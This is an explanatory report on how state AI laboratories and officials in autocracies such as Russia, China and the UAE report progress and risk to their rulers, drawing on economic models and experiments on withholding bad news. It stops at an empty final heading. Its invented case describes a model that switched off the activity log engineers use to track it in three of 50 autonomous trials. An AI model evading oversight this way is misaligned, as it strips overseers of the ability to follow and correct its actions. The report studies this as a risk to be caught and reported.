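# How scientists and state AI laboratories in autocracies report progress and risk to their rulers

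## Who reports to the ruler, and what is hard to check

A ruler who wants his country to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) rarely builds or tests a model himself. He learns what the laboratories have achieved, and what could go wrong, from upward reports, which are accounts of progress or risk that subordinates pass to a superior in anything from a written memo to a live demonstration. In an autocracy, where citizens cannot vote the ruler out, the people who make these reports usually owe him their posts and budgets. There is little direct evidence of how they report on AI, since rulers hear the important briefings in private. Outsiders see public meetings, exhibitions and official documents, and have to infer the rest.

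In an invented case, the head of a state AI laboratory has ten minutes with a ruler who expects a breakthrough. Her new model scored 75 percent on a test of 200 questions, which is exactly the figure in the plan. But her staff found 60 of those questions in the model's training text, and on the other 140 it scored only 66 percent. They also ran 50 trials in which the model carried out computer tasks on its own, and in three of them it switched off the log that engineers use to follow its actions. She must decide how much to tell the ruler about the weak result and the possible danger.

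### Personalist rule and its alternatives

The risk to a person who reports to the ruler depends partly on the regime. In a personalist autocracy, one person controls appointments, policy and the security services, with little check from party, army or courts. Scholars treat personalism as a matter of degree. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) lists the signs researchers look for in autocracies: whether the leader controls the major appointments in the ruling party and the security apparatus, whether he personally commands these bodies, and whether he created them. Its examples include Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and Idi Amin's Uganda.

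Other autocrats govern through an institution such as a ruling party, an officer corps or a royal family. Officials in such a system can have patrons besides the ruler, and the ruler can hear about a failing project from someone who does not answer to its head. It is less clear how well this works in practice. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) reviews research on promotions in China after Mao. One team found that the Communist Party used job rotation and internal promotion to keep competent people rising, while another found that nepotism mattered a great deal at the very top.

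Russia fits the personalist description closely. In *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?* (Good Authority, 2018), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright compared Russia with China and noted that Vladimir Putin headed no party, was running for president as an independent and had a National Guard loyal only to him.

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. Its president, Mohamed bin Zayed, also rules Abu Dhabi, the emirate behind most of the country's AI work. Power is concentrated in his family. His brother Tahnoon bin Zayed is national security adviser and also chairs G42, the country's best-known AI company. A warning about G42's systems would therefore go to a national security adviser who has a stake in the company's success.

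Scholars disagree about how far China has moved towards personalist rule under Xi Jinping. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, argued that Xi was taking the country back to personalistic dictatorship after decades of collective leadership. Frantz and her co-authors thought at the time that he had moved closer to such a dictatorship but had not established one, since he had risen through a strong party and had no security force of his own. By 2021 they were citing China as a formerly collegial regime that had drifted towards personalism. Other scholars hold that Xi still balances factions within a collective leadership.

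Accounts differ on why Xi Jinping purged senior officials in 2025 and 2026. Nye (2026), in *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders*, counts three sitting members of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, removed within one term, and sees a drive for absolute obedience that leads officials to put self-preservation before sound policy. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, examined the biographies of the dismissed officers and found more support for the view that most of the military purges are meant to clean up corrupt parts of the army before 2027. Under either account, an official who cannot tell why a colleague was removed has reason to be careful. Political Wire's *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials were sometimes withholding bad news from Xi and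 sometimes making up good news to please him.

### Kinds of state AI laboratory

A state AI laboratory, as the term is used here, is one that the state owns, mainly funds or directs. Four kinds matter.

The clearest example of a state company is Sber, Russia's largest bank, which is majority-owned by the state and makes the GigaChat model. State-backed institutes include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. These institutes live largely on public money and have no commercial business to support them if it stops. Abu Dhabi also has a ruler-sponsored university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which is even more openly tied to one man because it is named after the president.

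Private companies under state direction are the hardest to classify. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Beijing steers them. Government bodies set up an average of 238 new state venture-capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and a 2017 national plan directed this funding towards AI. During a crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, the authorities imposed record fines and state entities took seats on some companies' boards. Yet this control does not guarantee that leaders know what the companies are achieving. When the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the world frontier with its R1 model in early 2025, China's leaders were, in Singer and Sheehan's judgement, "seemingly surprised by their developers' success". If so, a laboratory made a major advance that its rulers had not grasped beforehand, whereas the usual worry is that laboratories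 exaggerate their progress.

### One report on its way up

In the invented case, the researcher who ran the tests knows the most. He wants credit for the model and good relations with his director. He chose the settings and decided which runs to count, so he can discard a bad run without anyone noticing. He may also have leaked the test questions by mistake.

The laboratory head wants money, chips, staff and another meeting. She can choose which of a dozen results represents the year's work, and she can keep the episode with the log inside the laboratory by filing it as an unfinished engineering matter. Recent examples from Russia show what she stands to gain. RIA Novosti's *Греф в четверг расскажет о внедрении ИИ в работу над обращениями граждан* (2026) announced that German Gref, the head of Sber, would tell Putin and his ministers on November 5 how AI was helping to handle citizens' appeals.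 At that meeting Putin called Sber one of the country's leaders in "sovereign" AI platforms, according to *Путин* (2026), from the state news agency Prime. Three weeks later he publicly thanked Sber and Gref for their work on AI, according to Prime's *Путин поблагодарил Сбер и Грефа за работу по развитию сферы ИИ* (2026). People in less senior positions receive lesser honours. Skoltech (2026) announced that the Russian government gave letters of appreciation in February 2026 to the director of the university's AI centre and several of its researchers.

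The laboratory's account goes next to a ministry official, who has often promised progress himself. Putin's 2019 decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* ordered a yearly report to the president on how the national AI strategy was going. An official who helps carry out a strategy is unlikely to want to describe it as failing. He cannot rerun the laboratory's test, but he can cut its caveats for length and merge its figures with those of other laboratories so that no single failure shows.

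Security agencies give the ruler another source of information. Their officers may have informants inside the laboratory, so they can contradict its head. But they also want a bigger role for their own service, which gives them more reason to emphasise leaks, sabotage and foreign influence than to explain a technical fault. They can also classify whatever they prefer not to discuss. Putin uses this channel for military AI. In December 2025, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025), he discussed AI for defence with the permanent members of his Security Council and turned first to the defence minister, Andrei Belousov.

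Russia has since brought these people together in a presidential commission on AI, which the law firm KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* describes as the headquarters of a three-tier system. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists Belousov, the head of the FSB security service, the finance minister and Gref among the members, and says the commission must analyse "key risks and threats" from AI. Gref, who heads the leading state laboratory, therefore helps to judge the dangers of his own products. According to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026), Putin's deputy chief of staff and a deputy prime minister chaired the second meeting, in July 2026, so what Putin heard of the discussion presumably depended on them.

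The ruler wants the breakthrough but does not want to be fooled. Egorov and Sonin describe his choice of informants as a dilemma. A free press would tell him more, but it would tell the public the same things. Secret services report only to him, but relying on them means he has to share power and spoils with them. Suspicion alone does not help much. According to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), Saddam Hussein had nuclear scientists he distrusted but could not audit. Subordinates study the ruler's public statements for clues to what he would like to hear, and the clues change. Putin used to say that a monopoly in AI would make its holder "ruler of the world", but RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he said even the newest models do not guarantee superiority.

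### False statement, selective wording, omission

The laboratory head can distort her report by stating something false, such as that the model scored 75 percent on questions it had never seen. A single researcher with access to the files could expose this.

She could say instead that the model "scored 75 percent on the test, in line with the plan". Every word is true, but this is still an overstatement because it claims more progress than her evidence supports. She knows about the 60 leaked questions, and the ruler does not. Such selective wording is safer for her because she can defend each phrase if challenged.

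Or she could describe the score honestly and not mention the log. This is omission, which means leaving a known failure or danger out of a report. It gives the ruler no claim to check, and it is the hardest of the three to prove afterwards because she can always reply that the matter seemed minor at the time. If she had reported the log, she would have been giving an early warning, which is bad news reported before the failure or harm is visible, and so before anyone can confirm that she was right to raise it.

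### How people measure AI progress

Laboratories support claims of progress mainly with benchmarks, demonstrations and adoption figures.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. The result is a simple percentage, which suits a short briefing, but interpreting it requires details that a layman does not know to ask about. One is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. In the invented case, the model answered 57 of the 60 leaked questions correctly and 93 of the other 140, so it scored 75 percent overall but only 66 percent on the questions that had not leaked. With 200 questions, a score of 75 percent also has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a three-point lead over a foreign rival may be due to chance. Researchers can also count the best of several attempts at each question, or choose a benchmark on which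 the model happens to do well.

Demonstrations are more persuasive and easier to stage. On November 26, 2026, Putin and the president of Kazakhstan, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, spent an hour and a half at Sber's AI exhibition in Moscow. In *Сбер и молот*, a report for the newspaper Kommersant, Kolesnikov (2026) describes a robot that said proudly that it had more than thirty degrees of freedom, and a film in which robots first fell over on the ice and then performed advanced skating figures. Kolesnikov wondered whether AI had helped to make the film and wrote that he would not believe it until he saw it with his own eyes. He added that the guests had no choice but to admire. Even an unedited demonstration shows visitors only that a system worked once on a task its makers chose, not how many rehearsals failed.

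Adoption figures are meant to show how widely people use AI. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that Putin wants its use to spread to every area of the economy and of people's lives, and a news report, *Putin orders major AI project* (2026), gives 2030 as the target year for all sectors. But the usual way of counting adoption doesn't distinguish a ministry that installs a chatbot nobody uses from one that halves its waiting times with AI, and the officials who must meet the target generally supply the figures.

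A ruler can try a chatbot himself. Putin has also had indirect exposure to one, since GigaChat helped sort the questions citizens sent him in 2024 and 2025, according to Prime. Such experience can show a ruler that a model plainly does not work, but not whether a competent model is two months or two years behind the best. Specialists can measure that gap by testing released systems, including Russia's sovereign models (models presented as built and run wholly within one country), but the ruler has to want such a test and then believe the testers over the laboratory.

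### Why danger is harder to show

An engineer who warns that a reactor may leak can cite past leaks and give a radiation dose in standard units. The laboratory head cannot do the same for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. No large disaster of this kind has happened, and specialists have no agreed unit for the risk. Her evidence is three runs out of 50, which is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. Nobody knows how to convert such a rate into the chance of serious harm outside the test.

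A warning this weak can disappear even if no one lies. Suppose the ministry asks for 20 more runs before it tells the ruler, and the problem occurs in 6 percent of runs. The chance that all 20 go smoothly is 0.94^20, or about 29 percent. The ministry would then receive a clean result although the model had not changed, and its officials could drop the matter in good faith.

Official language about AI risk also makes omissions easier to hide, because it covers political content as well as technical failures. Singer and Sheehan show that Chinese regulators built their first AI rules around controlling information and paid little attention to the safety questions then under discussion in the West. RT's *Путин* (2026) reports Putin as saying that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. That could refer to a model that evades its operators or to one that gives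 unwelcome answers about politics. A laboratory head can therefore fill the "risks" page of her report with true statements about forbidden content and foreign influence, and leave out the log of the model's behaviour.

The ruler also can't settle the question by consulting the most eminent experts, because they disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, while LeCun has dismissed such fears as overblown. An adviser can therefore quote a Turing Award winner whether he wants to play down the three runs or have the project stopped.

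## Theory: incentives to overstate progress and to stay silent about danger

An adviser who can quote a Turing Award winner in support of either view will tend to choose the one that does him the least harm. Economists study such choices with principal-agent models, in which a principal pays an agent to do work that the agent knows more about. Most of these models describe firms, banks or Soviet-style planning, and none was built for an AI laboratory. They can show when officials would benefit from misleading a ruler, but not how often officials do so.

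### Competition for funds

Suppose that five laboratories are equally good and that each honestly estimates its own results, with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The ruler funds the laboratory with the highest figure. The largest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the winning claim is about 11.6 points too high on average, even though no laboratory has lied. The excess would be 5.6 points with two laboratories and 15.4 with ten, so inviting more bids makes the winning claim more exaggerated on average.

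*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect disappointment. The recalculated figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) show that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart. If the true quality of the five laboratories also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected disappointment would fall from 11.6 to about 8.2 points, because the highest claim would more often come from the best laboratory.

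A winning laboratory that scores lower on a second test has therefore not necessarily lied. But laboratories can add deliberate overstatement to honest error, and competition puts those that don't at a disadvantage. In the illustration, each of the five laboratories has a 20 percent chance of winning when all are honest. If one adds 10 points to its figure while the others stay honest, its chance rises to about 49 percent. If the other four add 10 points and it does not, its chance falls to about 5 percent. If all five add 10 points, each again has a 20 percent chance, and the winning claim is 21.6 points too high.

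As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian discount, which moves each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. If true quality and error vary equally, the ruler should believe only half of the amount by which a claim exceeds the average. To do this he has to know how reliable the claims are, and the laboratories know that better than he does. If he instead takes 10 points off every figure, he penalises a laboratory that did not inflate its figure.

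### Why a single funder keeps paying for bad projects

Choosing a weak project does more damage because the ruler often keeps funding it after the weakness shows, and the people who run the project know this. János Kornai, who studied socialist economies, used the term "soft budget constraint" for the expectation that a failing project will get more money because the funder cannot bring himself to stop it. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that the problem can arise even when the funder cares only about money.

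In their model, a project is either good or poor, and at the start only its manager knows which. Each stage costs one unit of capital. A good project takes one stage and a poor one takes two, but the funder learns which kind he has only after paying for the first. Suppose a finished poor project is worth 1.3 units. Nobody would knowingly start it, since it costs 2. But once he has spent the first unit, the funder loses 0.7 in total if he finishes the project and 1 if he stops, so he pays for the second stage. A manager who foresees this, and who gains personally from a finished project, has good reason to present a poor project as a good one.

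The funder would do better if he could commit in advance to stop funding poor projects. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that splitting the money among several funders can achieve this. If the first funder has no capital left, the manager must go to a second, who wants a share of the return. The first funder then supervises less carefully, because part of the benefit goes to someone else. The finished project might be worth only 0.9, so nobody would pay another unit to finish it. Managers of poor projects can foresee this, so they don't apply.

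Threats are a weak substitute for this discipline. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a funder who needs a manager to complete a project cannot very credibly threaten her with jail. A ruler whose country has only a few people able to train a large AI model has much the same problem. But divided funding also discourages slow, very valuable projects, so a single patient funder has an advantage when a breakthrough takes many years.

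Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, add that a government that cares about employment as well as profit has even more reason than a bank to keep funding a failing project. Prestige presumably has the same effect, because a ruler who has publicly praised a sovereign model loses face as well as money by ending it.

Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and bureaucracy under soft and hard budget constraints*, applied the idea to research, where at first even the inventor doesn't know whether a project will be cheap or expensive. As Maskin and Xu explain, the inventor finds out during a research stage, and the funder finds out later. Suppose research costs 1, development costs 2, an expensive project needs a further 3, and the result is worth 4 on average. After the research stage, an inventor with an expensive project knows that finishing it would cost another 5, more than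 the result is worth, so he ought to stop. If he depends on several independent funders, he does stop, because he would never get the last 3 units. If he depends on the state alone, he says nothing and takes the money for development. By the time the state learns that the project is expensive, it has already paid for development, so it will pay the remaining 3 to get something worth 4.

A state that cannot stop bad projects has to try harder to avoid starting them, so it relies on expert panels and committees. *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* (Qian and Xu, 1992) describes how this screening leads officials to reject promising projects and delay innovation. According to Maskin and Xu, screening worked relatively well for aerospace, because engineers understood the physics from the outset, and badly for Soviet computers, because the science was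 still young. State AI laboratories could resemble either case. Experts can judge a plan to reproduce a published method much as they could judge a rocket design, but they have far less evidence to judge by when a laboratory head promises the ruler an entirely new route to advanced AI.

### What early bad news costs the ruler

The inventor in the last example knows that the project should stop, but he keeps quiet. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, asked what would make him speak. In their model, an agent decides how hard to work and then receives a private signal of how likely the project is to succeed. If he reports a bad signal, the principal can cancel the project. The best contract pays him most for success, less for a warning that leads to cancellation, and least for a failure he did not announce.

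In a simplified model, a scientist chooses between reporting bad news early and staying silent. Let q be the project's chance of success, B his reward if it succeeds and L his loss if it fails after he stayed silent. Silence is then worth qB − (1−q)L. With q = 0.2, B = 10 and L = 4, it is worth 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, so he reports the bad news if the penalty for doing so is 1 but hides it if the penalty is 3. With the same B and L, a penalty of 1 leads him to report whenever the chance of success is below about 21 percent, while a penalty of 3 lowers that threshold to about 7 percent.

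If the ruler punishes an early admission of trouble as harshly as a later failure, silence is always the better choice, because the project might still succeed. Harsh punishment for failure can encourage early warnings, but only if the ruler spares the people who give them. Levitt and Snyder cite police departments, where superiors severely punish any problem they discover, so officers learn to protect themselves and rarely report bad news.

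Paying researchers for bad news weakens their incentive to work hard. Suppose success pays 10, failure pays nothing, and hard work raises the chance of success from 20 to 60 percent. Hard work then adds 4 to a researcher's expected pay. If the ruler offers 3 for an early warning, an idle researcher can take the 3 instead of continuing with a project that would pay him 2 on average, so hard work adds only 3. To restore the original incentive, the ruler must raise the prize for success to about 11.7. Levitt and Snyder also found that the ruler should let some projects run even though he expects them to lose money, because cancelling a project deprives him of a result that would help show how hard the researcher worked.

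A warning costs the principal nothing extra if he responds without changing the project itself, for example by licensing another technology as a reserve. He still sees how the project turns out and can pay the agent accordingly. A ruler could respond this way to news that a home-built model is behind schedule. He could hardly do so if told that the model is dangerous, since he would want to stop it.

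All of this assumes that the ruler keeps his promises. A principal who cannot bind herself in advance will cancel every project she expects to lose money. Levitt and Snyder show that asking for early warnings may then reduce effort so much that she does better not to ask. Egorov and Sonin, in their review of authoritarian institutions, argue that autocrats find it harder to commit than democratic leaders do because they face fewer constraints. A scientist has little reason to trust a promise of leniency when no court or parliament can hold the ruler to it.

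The soft budget constraint also affects when a scientist reports bad news. The ruler may well stop a project if he hears bad news before most of the money is spent, but he is likely to continue if he hears it afterwards. So a laboratory head does best to stay quiet until then, and to report the difficulty together with a request for more money. Maskin and Xu describe a similar problem in a theory of bank rescues. If the government dismisses the managers of failing banks, they hide their losses by extending bad loans, and if it keeps them on, they exaggerate how much help they need. A laboratory head can similarly hide a failure by moving a missed target to the next version of the model.

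In a model by Sun (2024), an agent who could be dismissed pays to hide bad news whenever she gains enough by doing so. Once she has started, she may find it hard to stop. Putkaradze (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, considers an adviser who has already misled a dictator. Suppose that a programme is 20 points behind plan but the ruler believes it is 5 points behind. If the adviser tells the truth, the shortfall seems to grow by 15 points overnight, and he must either admit his earlier lies or look incompetent.

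Putkaradze assumes that deception never shrinks, and he adds random shocks to the economy. In his model, the dictator governs effectively for a few months to a year, and then the country declines for many years while the dictator thinks it is doing reasonably well. Putkaradze matched the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940, but one series of figures cannot show that false reports caused the decline. Much of the result also follows from the assumption that advisers never become more honest. He allows that a careful adviser could correct a small lie when ordinary fluctuations would hide the correction, which makes the system more stable.

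### When silence about danger is cheap

A failed project usually becomes visible in the end, whereas a danger may never lead to harm. In the invented case of the laboratory head, her model switched off its activity log in three of 50 trials. If she says nothing, probably nothing will happen while she is in her post. Her expected cost of silence is

[1 − (1 − p)^T] × chance of blame × penalty

where p is the yearly probability of serious harm and T is the number of years for which she can be held to account. The part in square brackets is the probability that harm occurs at least once in that time.

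Suppose p is 1 percent a year, T is five years, the chance of blame is 30 percent and the penalty is 100. The probability of harm over the five years is 4.9 percent, so her expected penalty for staying silent is about 1.5. If she is sure to lose 5 in money and favour by giving a warning, she stays silent. She would warn only if p were above about 3.6 percent a year. The calculation leaves out the damage to the country, so she would make the same choice whether the accident destroyed one computer centre or a city, provided that her own penalty was the same.

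Even if she were sure to be blamed, she would stay silent, because her expected loss from silence would be 4.9, slightly less than the 5 she would lose by warning. With the chance of blame unchanged, the ruler could get her to speak by raising the penalty from 100 to more than 340, or by keeping her answerable for about 18 years instead of five. It would be simpler to reduce her loss from warning, since she would speak if it were only 1.

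She has even less reason to report a danger when nobody can trace the harm. For example, an AI system might give a ministry slightly bad advice for years, or ten officials who knew about a fault might share the responsibility. If her chance of being blamed for harm is 3 percent, her expected loss from silence is about 0.15. Even if harm were certain, her expected loss would be only 3, and she would still keep quiet. She may also decide not to look for dangers. If investigators blame only the people who knew, she protects herself by never running the 50 trials, so a report that mentions no dangers may mean that nobody tested for them.

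Even if the ruler believes a scientist's warning and stops the project, she cannot prove that she was right, because the harm does not happen. Her rivals can then say that she deprived the country of a breakthrough.

If a catastrophe left nobody to assign blame, the laboratory head's expected penalty would be zero however likely the catastrophe was, though she would still risk her own life. Levitt and Snyder note in a footnote that nobody need worry whether an airline pilot will report a fault, because he flies with the passengers. But the pilot can expect his report to keep the aircraft on the ground, whereas the laboratory head does not know whether the ruler will listen, and another country may build the same system anyway.

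Her own survival therefore counts only in proportion to the chance that her warning prevents the disaster. Suppose she values her life at 1,000, ten times the earlier penalty, and the risk over five years is still 4.9 percent. If her warning has a one-in-five chance of preventing the disaster, it is worth 9.8 to her, more than the 5 she loses by speaking up, so she gives it. If the chance is one in 20, the warning is worth only about 2.5 and she stays silent. She must also believe in the danger, and a scientist who shares Yann LeCun's view that such fears are overblown will put p close to zero and see nothing to report.

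### Reasons to claim less or warn more

Laboratories can also have an incentive to understate their progress. Under the ratchet effect, people understate what they can do because good results lead to higher targets. Maskin and Xu attribute this to a planner who cannot commit to keeping a firm's terms unchanged after learning how much it can produce. Suppose a laboratory could score 80 this year and 82 next year, and earns a bonus each year it meets its target. This year's target is 70, and the ministry sets the next one five points above the last result. Reporting 80 would raise next year's target to 85, which the laboratory would miss. It can earn the bonus in both years by reporting 75, which makes the next target 80.

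Countable targets make it easier to misreport progress. *Haste Makes Waste*, a study of Chinese innovation subsidies, documents that central and local governments have set such targets since the mid-2000s, often for the total number of patents. Whether a laboratory overstates or understates its progress should depend on how it is funded. A laboratory competing for new funds benefits from reporting a high figure. One with a secure budget, whose ministry compares it with its own past results, has reason to report a low figure because a high one would mean more work the next year.

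A person who expects the ruler to hold him to a promise also has reason to promise little. German physicists made modest promises about nuclear research during the Second World War, but Iraqi weapons scientists promised Saddam Hussein results by dates that they then missed. The incentive to promise little is probably stronger when the result is due next year than when it is due in ten years, because missing the later date is mostly a problem for the person's successor.

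Security officials can gain by warning of foreign spies, since this may bring the bigger role they want for their service. They therefore have reason to warn even when the risk is very small.

A security service can still be a useful check on a laboratory, because its officers did not build the model. Levitt and Snyder make this point about independent auditors, who can report bad news freely since they are not responsible for it. They add that an auditor who has overlooked a fraud has a reason to hide it. The same would apply to a security service that had approved a system or used it in its own work.

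The ruler has a strong reason to want the truth, because he might lose his power or his life if his officials cannot control an AI system. He can order a second test or reward a rival for finding faults. But his wish to survive also affects whom he chooses as advisers, which can make their advice worse.

### How repression worsens advice

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model what they call degenerate autocracy, in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. In each period the leader is either vulnerable to the opposition or safe, but does not know which. He can choose a burdensome policy that protects him in either case, or an easier one that brings him down if he is vulnerable. To help him decide, he appoints an adviser, who receives a signal about whether the leader is vulnerable. A more competent adviser receives a more accurate signal.

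The opposition would reward an adviser who helped it to win. An adviser who sees that the leader is vulnerable can therefore tell him that all is well, let him choose the wrong policy and collect the reward from his successor. He does this if the reward is larger than

w + (w + F) × (1 − h)(1 − a) / (h × a)

where w is his pay for loyalty, F is his punishment if he lies and the leader survives, h is the chance that the leader is vulnerable and a is the accuracy of the signal.

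Suppose that w is 1, F is 4 and h is 20 percent. After an alarming signal, an adviser whose signal is right 90 percent of the time will put the chance that the leader is vulnerable at 69 percent and will betray the leader for any reward above 3.2. An adviser whose signal is right only 60 percent of the time will put that chance at 27 percent and will need a reward above 14.3. The less accurate adviser is more loyal only because he is less sure that betrayal would succeed.

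A leader who expects to die if he loses power cares more about loyalty, so he picks less competent advisers. Killing his opponents makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it also gives a future winner reason to kill him. As the stakes rise, he chooses even less competent advisers and becomes more likely to make a fatal mistake. Egorov and Sonin show that this outcome is always possible in their model, but under some conditions there is also a better one, in which winners spare losers and leaders can appoint competent advisers. A leader can appoint more competent people to a council of two, because each adviser must consider that the other may tell the truth. Even then, higher stakes lead him to choose less competent advisers.

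The model does not fit AI reporting exactly. In the model, the adviser lies about the ruler's grip on power to help the opposition, not because he fears the ruler's anger. A laboratory head who inflates a test score is seldom planning a coup, and her skill in training AI systems does not help her judge when the ruler is vulnerable. A ruler could therefore tolerate brilliant engineers and insist on loyalty only from the officials who pass on their reports. Those officials might then sincerely repeat a false claim because they could not see what was wrong with it.

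Egorov and Sonin believe that the worst decisions happen this way. They attribute Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and Putin's invasion of Ukraine to inner circles that failed to warn them of the likely disaster, rather than to treason. They note that Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. A former bodyguard also sits on Putin's new AI commission.

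These cases illustrate the model but cannot test it, because Egorov and Sonin built it to explain such disasters. They also discuss a possible counterexample, Francisco Franco's appointment of competent economic reformers in Spain in 1957–59, after almost two decades in power. They consider this consistent with their theory because repression had fallen sharply by then.

### Researchers, laboratory heads and security officials

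The blame calculation gives different results for different people. The values in this table are invented. The risk of harm is 1 percent a year for five years, and the penalty is 100 for everyone.

| Who could warn, and of what | Chance of blame | Expected cost of silence | Cost of warning | Yearly risk above which a warning pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, of a fault he found in a test | 5% | 0.2 | 2 | 9.7% |
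| Laboratory head, of a fault in her model | 60% | 2.9 | 15 | 5.6% |
| Security official, of a fault in a system his service runs | 50% | 2.5 | 10 | 4.4% |
| Security official, of theft by foreign spies | 50% | 2.5 | −3 (a gain) | Any |

With these values, the researcher would lose less than the laboratory head by speaking up, but the risk must be higher before he does so, because hardly anyone would blame him for staying silent. He can also tell his director, which is easier than going to the ruler, does him little harm and makes the fault her problem. He is likely to be more careful than she is when claiming progress, at least in published papers, because other specialists can rerun his tests and he wants their respect. But he too may lose his job if the project ends, so he has no reason to correct her when she exaggerates to the ministry.

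The laboratory head competes directly for money, so she has the strongest reason to overstate progress. She is also the person the ruler would most easily blame for an accident. She can protect both her funding and herself by writing a warning that nobody notices, such as a line in an annex about further work on reliability. The warning does her almost no harm now, and after an accident she can produce it as proof that she spoke up.

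A security official gains little by inflating the results of a laboratory he does not control, and he may gain by exposing its failures. He has more reason to exaggerate the progress of foreign rivals, because it makes his own work seem urgent. This can also help the laboratory head, who can ask for more money to catch up. The ruler would then hear the same claim from two people who seem independent, though neither has a reason to question it.

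### Predictions that evidence could refute

Several predictions follow from these arguments, and archives, experiments or outside tests could show them to be wrong.

- When independent testers re-examine the claims that won funding, the results should fall short by more than honest error and selection can explain. The gap should be larger for laboratories that compete for a ruler's money than for those with secure budgets. If the gap is no larger than selection alone would produce, there is no need to suppose deliberate overstatement.
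- Reports of serious technical trouble should cluster after the ruler has committed most of the money, and they should often come with a request for more. The soft-budget account would be in difficulty if laboratory heads regularly reported such trouble at the research stage, when he could still stop cheaply.
- Subordinates should give more early warnings to rulers who have spared earlier messengers than to rulers who have punished them. If both kinds of ruler hear bad news equally early, the personal cost of reporting matters less than Levitt and Snyder's model implies.
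- A laboratory's internal records should mention loss of control more often, relative to theft, sabotage and forbidden content, than its reports to the ruler do. If the proportions are the same, the incentives described here are not filtering the warnings.
- Engineers should warn more readily about faults that investigators could trace to them than about equally serious faults that nobody could trace.
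- Promises due within a year or two should be more modest than promises due after the person who makes them expects to have left.
- As a ruler becomes more repressive, he should appoint less competent people to the posts between the laboratories and himself. Egorov and Sonin's argument would lose force if their technical competence stayed the same or improved.

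## Experiments on passing bad news to superiors

Researchers can test on a small scale the prediction that subordinates give more early warnings to a superior who doesn't punish them for bad news. Since 1970, psychologists and management scholars have given people bad news meant for someone else and recorded whether they passed it on. Most of the subjects were students or company staff who risked little more than embarrassment or a small sum of money. None of those described here was an official in an autocracy who risked prison. The experiments can therefore show what makes people more or less candid, but not how often a laboratory head would mislead a dictator.

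### Keeping quiet

In 1970, the psychologists Rosen and Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", after an experiment. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes how it worked. While each of 36 subjects worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant, who was not in the room, should call home for some good news or, in other cases, some bad news. An actor playing that participant then arrived, and 35 of the 36 subjects mentioned the message. Of those with good news, 82 percent also said it was good, but only 26 percent of those with bad news said it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Anyone with bad news who answered no was making a false statement as well as withholding information.

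In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people would tell a bystander bad news that they kept from the person it concerned. Subjects took a phone message for one of two actors who had left a waiting room. If the other actor came back first, 85 percent of subjects told him about the call and whether the news was good or bad. If the person concerned came back, every subject passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. In the same way, all the engineers in a laboratory might know that a model was failing, and security officers might hear it from informants, while nobody told the director who had promised the ruler success.

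People show the MUM effect even when they have little to fear. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked American students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result and that the friend, who needed to pass to graduate on time, asked them about it. Across the 309 answers analysed, reluctance to tell averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed, a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations. Reluctance was closely associated with fear of distressing the friend (a standardised coefficient of 0.79, where 0 means no association) and only weakly with fear of blame (0.12). Fear of blame would probably matter more to a laboratory head reporting to a ruler, who is not a close friend and may hold her responsible. But the result suggests that subordinates would withhold some bad news even from a ruler who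 never punished anyone.

People also seem more likely to hold back bad news when it is vague. The University of Exeter's *A quarter of managers withhold feedback* describes an online experiment in which 2,620 people played managers and workers. According to the University of Portsmouth's announcement of the same study, about one manager in four withheld feedback on a worker's performance, even when it was good. Managers withheld negative feedback more often when it was imprecise or could not affect the worker's next decision. They were passing news down the hierarchy, so they may have wanted to protect the workers' self-esteem. If people behave the same way towards their superiors, they are especially likely to withhold warnings about loss of control, because the evidence is often as weak as three odd runs out of 50.

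### Blaming the messenger

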